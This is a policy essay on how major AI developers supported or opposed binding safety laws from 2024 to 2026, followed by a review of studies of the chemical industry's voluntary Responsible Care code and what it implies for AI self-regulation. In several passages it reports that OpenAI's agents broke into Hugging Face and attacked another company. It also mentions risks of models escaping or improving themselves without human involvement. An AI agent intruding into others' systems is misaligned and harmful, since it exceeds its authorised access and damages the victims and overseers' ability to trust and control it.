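A law could make OpenAI, Anthropic and every other developer it covered slow down during the same six weeks. Companies' statements about such laws are therefore a good test of why they refuse to restrain themselves voluntarily. A company that mainly fears losing to its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all equally, while one that dislikes the cost or wants to keep its freedom of action should oppose both voluntary restraint and the rule.

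In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two companies get 2 each if both race and 3 each if both pause, so a law that makes both pause leaves each better off by 1. If each got only 1.5 when both paused, because both would give up growth, the same law would leave each worse off by 0.5. Both would then lobby against it, even though each would still want the other to pause.

A law is a good test of whether companies support binding rules only if it would burden those companies. Most large developers already publish a safety framework, so they could support a law requiring one for almost any reason.

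### Bills that could stop a release

In 2024 California came close to enacting SB 1047, a burdensome bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, an annual outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm.

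OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, although it would have bound their American rivals too. OpenAI argued that frontier AI was a matter for Congress and that the bill might drive companies out of the state. Three months earlier, all three companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. SB 1047 would have turned a similar promise into a legal duty, and the state's attorney general could have sued over a breach. A company's wish to remain the judge of its own models can explain why it would make the promise but oppose the duty, which fear of American rivals can't.

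Anthropic refused to support the first version of California's SB 1047. It asked legislators to drop enforcement of safety rules before a catastrophe and instead punish companies that caused one. After amendments, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Musk also supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

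None of the state laws that did pass bans unsafe releases. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

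Companies found these laws easier to support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic had limited itself to transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, and a premature law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. This is a fair argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a general duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model.

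OpenAI's record on SB 53 is in dispute. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), lists SB 53 and RAISE among the laws the company has supported. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI once fought. In August 2025, while the bill was pending, Lehane urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed Europe's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. That would have spared OpenAI most of the new duties. OpenAI welcomed the law after Newsom signed it.

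### Europe's code and the campaign against state laws

The European Union's AI Act binds anyone who sells a general-purpose AI model in Europe. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they largely set themselves.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though Google said when it signed that the AI Act and the code might slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act applied to companies whether they signed or not, so signing added little to their burden. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the companies support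 binding rules, but Meta's refusal is fairly strong evidence that it opposes them.

In the United States, several companies asked the federal government to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. Axios reported in *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) that by March 2025 the top companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House that month for relief from state rules. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the freeze as too blunt, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

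A company worried about competition could reasonably prefer one federal standard to fifty state ones, because it would bind rivals more evenly. But freezing state laws without setting a federal standard would leave no company bound by either. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return for relief from state law, so it would have replaced binding rules with optional ones. On this evidence, in both 2024 and 2025 OpenAI failed the test of supporting rules that would bind all the companies.

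### Money for candidates

Donors connected to the AI companies have also paid for election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures below are as of June or July 2026 and come from two trackers, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* and Citation Needed.

| Network | What it wants | Main known donors | Spent |
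|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules instead of state ones | $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $26.3 million |
| Meta's committees | State politicians who favour AI | $65 million from Meta, in two committees that were still dormant | $1.9 million |
| Public First | Stronger safety rules, and no freeze on state laws | $20 million from Anthropic, $30 million from undisclosed donors | $24.7 million |

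Futurism's *Influencer Era* put Leading the Future's fundraising above $125 million in April, while Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported more than $75 million in June. The figures probably differ because the higher one includes pledges. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's main committee still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $20 million to two affiliates. Public First had $51.2 million left, so the two sides had about the same amount if that $20 million is counted.

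Brockman's donation was personal, so OpenAI can support a law while its president pays to defeat the person who wrote it. Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future opposed him, Public First backed him, and he lost the Democratic primary, CNBC reported. Legislators elsewhere who are considering a similar law will probably pay more attention to his defeat than to OpenAI's endorsement.

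Anthropic donated $20 million to the other side under its own name. That is a lot in politics, but it is less than one day's revenue for Anthropic, based on the $10 billion Amodei gave for 2025. The donation is good evidence of which laws Anthropic wants, but little evidence of how much it would give up to get them.

The campaign against regulation doesn't seem to have worked. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs changed tactics in October after a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans these PACs backed lost in November. But Republicans lost both houses of Congress that month, so AI may have had little to do with their defeats.

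### What the companies asked for in 2026

In his June essay, Amodei went far beyond transparency and called for mandatory testing of models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the model's release. Amodei compared this with the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft, though he would also accept private testers that the government licensed and inspected. He said AI might later need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials.

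Amodei was now asking for the government to have the power to act before any harm occurred, which Anthropic had resisted in SB 1047. He says his reason is that the risks have arrived, above all Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July with 1,134 initial signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted the US to help build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to pause or slow down at that point.

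One would expect people who want to slow down but don't trust their rivals to ask for help with verification. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." His criticism is unfair to most of the signatories, who are employees, but it does apply to Amodei. The signatories had conceded that no company or country would slow down alone, yet Anthropic slowed down on its own four months later, though only for a few weeks.

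OpenAI changed its position between May and September. In May, Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) summarised Lehane as saying that AI companies need "light regs". Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not require the company to disclose the break-in. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or testing. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules, with shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described the change as a U-turn.

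Lehane also endorsed four California bills. Their contents make the endorsement less impressive.

| Bill | Who would have new duties |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Organisations that want official recognition as AI safety assessors |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors |
| SB 1119 | Companies whose companion chatbots children use |
| AB 1864 | Companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for it |

Of the four bills, only SB 1119 puts duties on AI developers themselves, and it does not address catastrophic risk. None of the four could delay the training or release of a frontier model. The legislature had already passed them all, so OpenAI's support could affect only whether the governor signed them. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

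Less than a week later OpenAI went further and backed the part of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that OpenAI had never supported a federal requirement of this kind.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

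1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its release, its training or its internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
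5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle goes further than the June essay, which covered only release. The fifth would make pacing an enforceable restraint, at least within one country. Amodei wants a law for the same reason the competition explanation gives. He argues that a single company that defects can endanger everyone, even if most of the others operate safely.

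He also asked for a defined administrative process, so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Over the summer, the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. A company that has lost sales this way may prefer a strict law to unpredictable government intervention, whatever it thinks about extinction.

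### How the companies differ

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Binding rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Signed | Wants mandatory testing, a power to block and a limit on pace |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Wants national rules and outside audits |
| Google | Opposed | Signed, with reservations | Hassabis wants a body to review models before launch |
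| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed the safety chapter only | Musk endorsed pacing without naming a law |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Zuckerberg opposes tight control |

Anthropic comes closest to consistently supporting rules that would bind all the companies. It has asked for such rules, including ones that could stop its own products, and has spent money to help elect people who might pass them. Its doubts about SB 1047 and its preference for transparency laws until 2026 count against it.

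Competition alone can't explain OpenAI's record, because the company had the same rivals in 2024, when it opposed binding rules, as in 2026, when it asked for them. By September 2026, however, its own models had attacked another company and legislators had become more interested in regulation. This fits well with the model of companies that offer just enough to prevent a worse law. It fits equally well with a sincere change of mind after a frightening accident, and the two are hard to tell apart this soon.

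Meta has consistently opposed rules that would bind every company, but its leaders never claimed to fear extinction, so its conduct doesn't contradict its statements. Zuckerberg described rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" the same day his chief scientist signed the employees' letter. Google's position is less clear, because Hassabis has asked for a review body but the company opposed SB 1047 and asked for pre-emption, and Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. Musk supported SB 1047 when xAI was well behind OpenAI, so xAI had less to lose from the bill than a leading company did.

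### The White House tells the companies to do it themselves

The companies' main audience, the federal government, rejected their appeals. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China, and he preferred that technology companies take the lead in making AI safer.

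David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and still chairs the president's science council, dared the companies to slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could "agree not to build it". But he rejected an antitrust waiver and government approval. In his view, the market already disciplines the companies, as does product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm done by their products.

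Liability may work well for ordinary accidents, and the European Union is extending strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. But it works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and so has too little reason to prevent harm that would far exceed its assets. If the harm were human extinction, there would be no courts to hear the case. Liability also gives a company no assurance that its rivals are slowing down too.

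Sacks's dare seems to have had some effect on the companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman answered two days later, saying OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress but that pacing is not stopping. The delays since then have lasted weeks. Amodei thinks delays of months or years would help most, but both companies still leave those to government.

### Who would gain from the rules?

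Critics of the companies' proposals often accuse them of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would force rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He believes Amodei is sincere, but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause gives that prediction some support.

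Karpf's most practical objection concerns embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and that one who earns the same will depend on money from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have the government and the threat of large fines behind them.

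This is a good argument against voluntary evaluators and a reason to support mandatory ones, which Amodei also wants. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is weaker. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

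The companies' best reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that their proposals would bind them first. Lehane wants national rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and Amodei's testing would begin above a threshold of computing power. Both proposals would exempt start-ups, which would defeat the aim described in the bootlegger theory of using fixed costs to drive out small competitors. A power to block releases would also first affect the company with the most capable model, which in 2026 was often Anthropic.

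Even with the exemptions, the rules could favour one large company over another. If Anthropic were two months ahead of a rival and a law halved the speed of both, the rival would need four months to reach Anthropic's current position, so Anthropic's lead would double. A waiting period could instead shrink the lead if it applied only to models more capable than any before them, because the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up. But if it applied to any model much better than the same company's previous one, every company would wait and the leader would stay ahead. Amodei's proposal, as Stanton quotes it, could mean either, so whoever drafts the law will have to choose.

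### Rivals abroad and bills at home

A national law can't bind every rival. The economist Christian Catalini responded to the employees' letter by asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" A company could therefore oppose an American law out of a real fear of competition, which makes the test less decisive. To address this problem, Amodei would combine domestic limits with measures that hold China back. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese developers from renting computers in foreign data centres, and prevent them from stealing model weights or training on the outputs of American models.

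If those measures work, they give the United States a large enough lead over China to take more time on safety. They would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, so Anthropic gives up nothing by supporting them. Competition with China doesn't justify opposing every law, however. SB 53 and RAISE mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, which would hardly slow them enough for China to catch up.

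A company can also support regulation in general but object to each specific bill. In 2024 OpenAI wanted federal law instead of SB 1047, though Congress was not close to passing one. Opposing a bill that might pass in favor of one that won't is an easy way to stay unregulated, but it can also reflect a sincere view about which government should act. Outsiders can judge only by whether the company ever backs a specific bill, with penalties, before its passage is certain. Anthropic did so with SB 53. OpenAI has begun to do so with the FRONTIER Act, but it backs only part of the bill.

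Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. As long as a veto is likely, a company can ask for strict federal rules with little risk of having to obey them. Its support will be more convincing if it continues even when a bill has the votes to override a veto.

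## Chemicals: statistical studies of a voluntary safety code

As long as a presidential veto prevents strict federal rules, restraint on AI companies will have to come mostly from voluntary rules. Those rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. But the American chemical industry has run a voluntary safety code called Responsible Care since the late 1980s, and researchers have compared the pollution, accidents and share prices of companies that joined with those of companies that didn't.

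### How Responsible Care began

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King (2008) write in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. They quote a vice president of Dow Chemical who concluded that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

He had good reason to think so. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged in industries that the public saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

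The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it the following year. Joining the association was voluntary, but every member had to take part in the code. The roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, and the safe use of products. They required companies to adopt these practices but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose the amount and the method. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

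Nobody from outside checked whether members complied. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to remove any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

The association had several reasons to be lenient. Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. The association also wanted to keep as many members as possible, and its board consisted of executives from the companies it would have had to punish. It relied on embarrassment instead, through regular meetings where chief executives from leading companies pressed the laggards to improve.

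The code required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about these policies. Only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

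### Did members improve faster than non-members?

Since 1987, American law has required factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care at any one time, and they owned about a third of the plants.

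A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its line of business. A plant that released more than predicted was considered dirty for its type, and a company was considered to have improved if its plants' emissions fell relative to the predictions from one year to the next.

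By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The estimate with these controls relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the code did harm, but they are more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

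The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period. Its progress accelerated after 1990, but only because non-members sped up, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the code drew public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it may have worked best on companies that never signed. Lenox credited most of the industry's progress to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

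### Which companies joined

A voluntary code suffers from adverse selection if it attracts the companies that most need to look responsible. King and Lenox found that members in 1990 were dirtier than other companies in the same line of business and more likely to be in dirty lines of business. Members were also larger, more focused on chemicals, and better known, which the researchers measured by asking business students which companies they recognised.

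A dirty company may join the code to hide among more responsible members and, if it has an accident, to say that it was following accepted practice. It also has a legitimate reason to join, because it has the most to learn from companies that have already cleaned up. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left, so companies joining and leaving at least did not make the membership steadily dirtier.

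Members also got some relief from regulators. In *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members' plants had fewer planned government safety inspections than non-members' plants. Planned inspections are the best test of leniency because a plant's current performance doesn't trigger them. Companies with safety problems to hide would value having fewer inspections most.

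Expelling members may reduce adverse selection, in which a code attracts the worst performers. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared the codes of four trade associations and concluded that a code needs explicit penalties, such as expulsion, to avoid this. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection as one of three basic obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding and moral hazard, which here means joining and then making less effort.

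Adverse selection also makes a code's effect hard to measure. Suppose member companies would emit 120 units per plant without the code and emit 110 with it, while non-members emit 100. A simple comparison would show members to be 10 percent dirtier, even though the code had cut their pollution by about 8 percent. The bias can go the other way if companies that already planned to clean up join for the publicity, because the code will then appear to have caused improvements they would have made anyway.

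### More pollution but fewer accidents

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. In their hypothetical example, local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes the code cheaper for Dow to follow and Dow more likely to join. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also comes under the code, even though it has faced no local pressure. Any resulting change in that plant's pollution should be due to the code.

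They estimated that joining the code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4 percent a year, so that rise would cancel three to four years of the decline.

That exact figure deserves some caution. The same researchers' earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a slightly smaller sample and mostly found no significant effect, though some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7 to 9 percent. The size of the increase also depends on how one handles selection. In the draft, members' plants polluted about 20 percent more for their size in a simple comparison, but only 3 to 5 percent more after correcting for selection, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither version of the paper found that the code reduced pollution on average, and neither did King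 and Lenox.

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that the code cut members' accidents by 69 percent. They counted only the 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Readers can compare the results of different methods in their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

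| Method | Accidents per 100 members' plants a year | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figures | 1.59 | 1.12 at non-members' plants | 0.47 more |
| Matching members' plants with similar non-members' | 1.59 | About 2.25 | 0.66 fewer |
| Full statistical model | 1.32 | 4.31 at the same plants without the code | 2.99 fewer |

(The 2.25 is the members' actual rate plus the estimated reduction.)

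Members had more accidents than non-members, and the code appears to have reduced accidents only after a correction for the kind of plants members owned. The full model implies that without the code, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. That is possible, since members' plants tended to be larger and more hazardous, but the result is weak evidence for such a large difference because it passes only the loosest conventional test of significance. The matching estimate, a reduction of about 29 percent, is easier to believe and still substantial, but matching can account only for differences between plants that the researchers could observe.

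If both results are right, the most likely explanation is that preventing accidents saved companies money, while cutting pollution often did not. An explosion destroys a company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the code made chief executives more attentive to safety, since they had to sign the annual reports and answer to their peers. Workers then had their own reasons to follow safer procedures. Reducing pollution often required expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals on the reporting list, so a company could release them without paying for the harm.

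Membership may even have made it easier to pollute, because a company that has signalled good intentions by joining faces less pressure from its neighbours and customers. The draft found some support for this. Cleaner plants were more likely to let their pollution rise after joining, while the dirtiest showed some signs of improvement.

### What the code did for share prices

The code was created because one company's accident hurt all the others, and Barnett and King tested whether it had solved that problem. They studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days, compared with what would be expected from the overall market. Their sample had 735 companies.

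Before Bhopal, an accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1 percent. After that, it was negligible.

Barnett and King tested whether the drop after 1989 happened because investors had begun to forget Bhopal. Adding the time since the disaster to their model explained nothing more. They also found that, once the code existed, accidents at members' plants did less damage to other companies than accidents elsewhere, which fading memories would not explain. The comparison with the years before Bhopal is weaker because those years contain only about 4 percent of the observations.

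When a member had an accident, the code protected the shares of non-members as much as those of other members. Non-members were therefore free riders, yet the code survived. Large, well-known companies may have had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that they were willing to pay for everyone.

How the code reassured investors is less certain. Barnett and King think it worked by improving communication. Members held thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and coordinated a quick response when an accident happened. Investors may also have noticed that members' plants were becoming safer. But if Barnett and King are right, a code can protect an industry's reputation without making its members behave better, which is what a sceptic would suspect of a risk statement. Such a code could also reduce the pressure for a law by calming the public,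 as in the models of companies that restrain themselves to forestall one.

Government regulation expanded despite the voluntary code. When the code began, government rules covered 13 percent of the activities it required. By 2002 they covered 75 percent, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Members then gained little by promising to do what the law already required, and some began to distance themselves from the code.

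### Outside auditors made little difference

In 2002 the association decided to require independent audits, and it launched the new system in 2005. Every member had to pass its first audit by the end of 2007 and then renew its certificate every three years. Andrew King believes that his research with Lenox helped lead to the audit requirement. He argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective codes need impartial checks and some outside power to discipline members, such as the threat of regulation.

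The audits don't seem to have changed emissions or accidents much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at plants outside the code, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either.

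The content of the audits may explain why. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals, measuring progress and correcting mistakes. They did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass if it documented its system well.

But audits of this kind are sometimes useful. The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and two careful studies cited by Vidovic and colleagues found that plants certified under that standard cut their pollution more than others did. By 2005 there may also have been few easy improvements left for an auditor to prompt. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in members' accidents from 1995 to 2010, and they suggest that the code's benefits came early or that the rest of the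 industry caught up.

The association still requires audits, and nearly 1,200 plants now undergo them, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council also reports that members have cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. That figure can't show that the code works without a comparison to companies outside it. In the 1990s, members could have advertised large reductions while improving more slowly than other companies.

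### Reviews of other voluntary schemes

Evidence on voluntary programmes other than Responsible Care is mixed. Vidovic and colleagues list several studies in which American programmes reduced pollution and several in which they did not. Some of the conflicting studies are of the same programme, a government scheme called 33/50 that asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals in the early 1990s, so the disagreement is partly about statistical methods.

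In 2015 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, published a much broader review, *Using Regulation as a Last Resort*. It judged 161 voluntary schemes by whether their targets were ambitious, whether they met them, and whether enough companies took part. More than 80 percent performed poorly on at least one of these criteria.

The charity favours stronger regulation, and its test is strict. A scheme with an independent 58 percent chance of passing each of the three criteria would pass all three only about 20 percent of the time. The strictness is reasonable, though, because a scheme will not achieve much if hardly anyone joins, however ambitious its targets, or if everyone joins because it requires nothing.

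### DuPont and the ozone layer

One chemical company, DuPont, did give up an entire product line. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1975 DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer.

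This conditional pause, like the promises AI companies made in Seoul, left the company to decide whether the condition had been met. For more than a decade, DuPont judged that it had not. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but DuPont opposed further limits through an industry alliance and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely.

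British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont endorsed international limits the following year. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Early in 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to keep its 1975 promise. Its chairman refused on 4 March, saying the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-led panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

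The NASA report best explains the date of the decision. But DuPont had known about the Antarctic hole for nearly three years, so evidence alone does not explain why the company acted. By March 1988 it also had much less to lose by stopping. The treaty was already set to eliminate half the market, and it prevented rivals from expanding to take DuPont's customers. If DuPont had stopped alone in 1975, its competitors could have replaced most of its output.

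Substitutes also made the decision easier, and DuPont was well placed to sell them. But they cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. That is probably why DuPont lost interest in substitutes around 1980 and returned to them once limits looked likely. The rule for all producers therefore seems to have mattered most, because it protected DuPont from its rivals and created a market for substitutes. The new evidence then persuaded DuPont to go further than the treaty required.

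CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. Frontier models are nearly the whole business for OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company has a safer substitute to sell during a long pause, so a binding rule would solve only part of their problem.

### How far this applies to AI companies

AI companies share some of the conditions that produced Responsible Care. The public doesn't trust them, and an accident at one can damage the others. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, rivals soon had to answer questions about their own models. These conditions give the largest companies a reason to pay for a common code, even if smaller ones benefit without contributing, but also a reason to pay for advertising. King and Lenox note that the chemical companies set out to protect their reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people think without solving the problem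 itself.

The accident studies are more encouraging, because they suggest that a voluntary code can work where companies suffer much of the harm from their own failures. An AI company is hurt directly if its model escapes or its weights are stolen, so voluntary rules on containment and security have a fair chance of working. Slowing down is more like cutting pollution, because the company pays for it and most of the benefit goes to others. The studies measured ordinary accidents, which happen often enough to study statistically, so they can't show whether a code prevents disasters on the scale of Bhopal or worse.

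AI has only a handful of leading companies, so it looks more like American nuclear power than like chemicals. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees considered it highly successful. King and Lenox point out that the institute had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that a government regulator stood behind it. Twice the institute passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Of these advantages, AI has only the small number of companies. They compete fiercely, and the US government has used its power over them erratically.

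Holding foreign companies to a voluntary code is also difficult. Responsible Care has spread to about 60 countries, but a chapter in *Voluntary Codes* observes that many national associations don't require their members to take part. A Chinese developer could likewise sign a global AI code that required much less of it in China.

The White House accord of September 2026, which requires audits but sets no danger threshold, resembles Responsible Care after 2005 more than it resembles the nuclear institute. If its auditors check only whether a company has the right procedures, the chemical evidence suggests they will change little. They would be more likely to make a difference if they also tested whether the safeguards worked and published the results.

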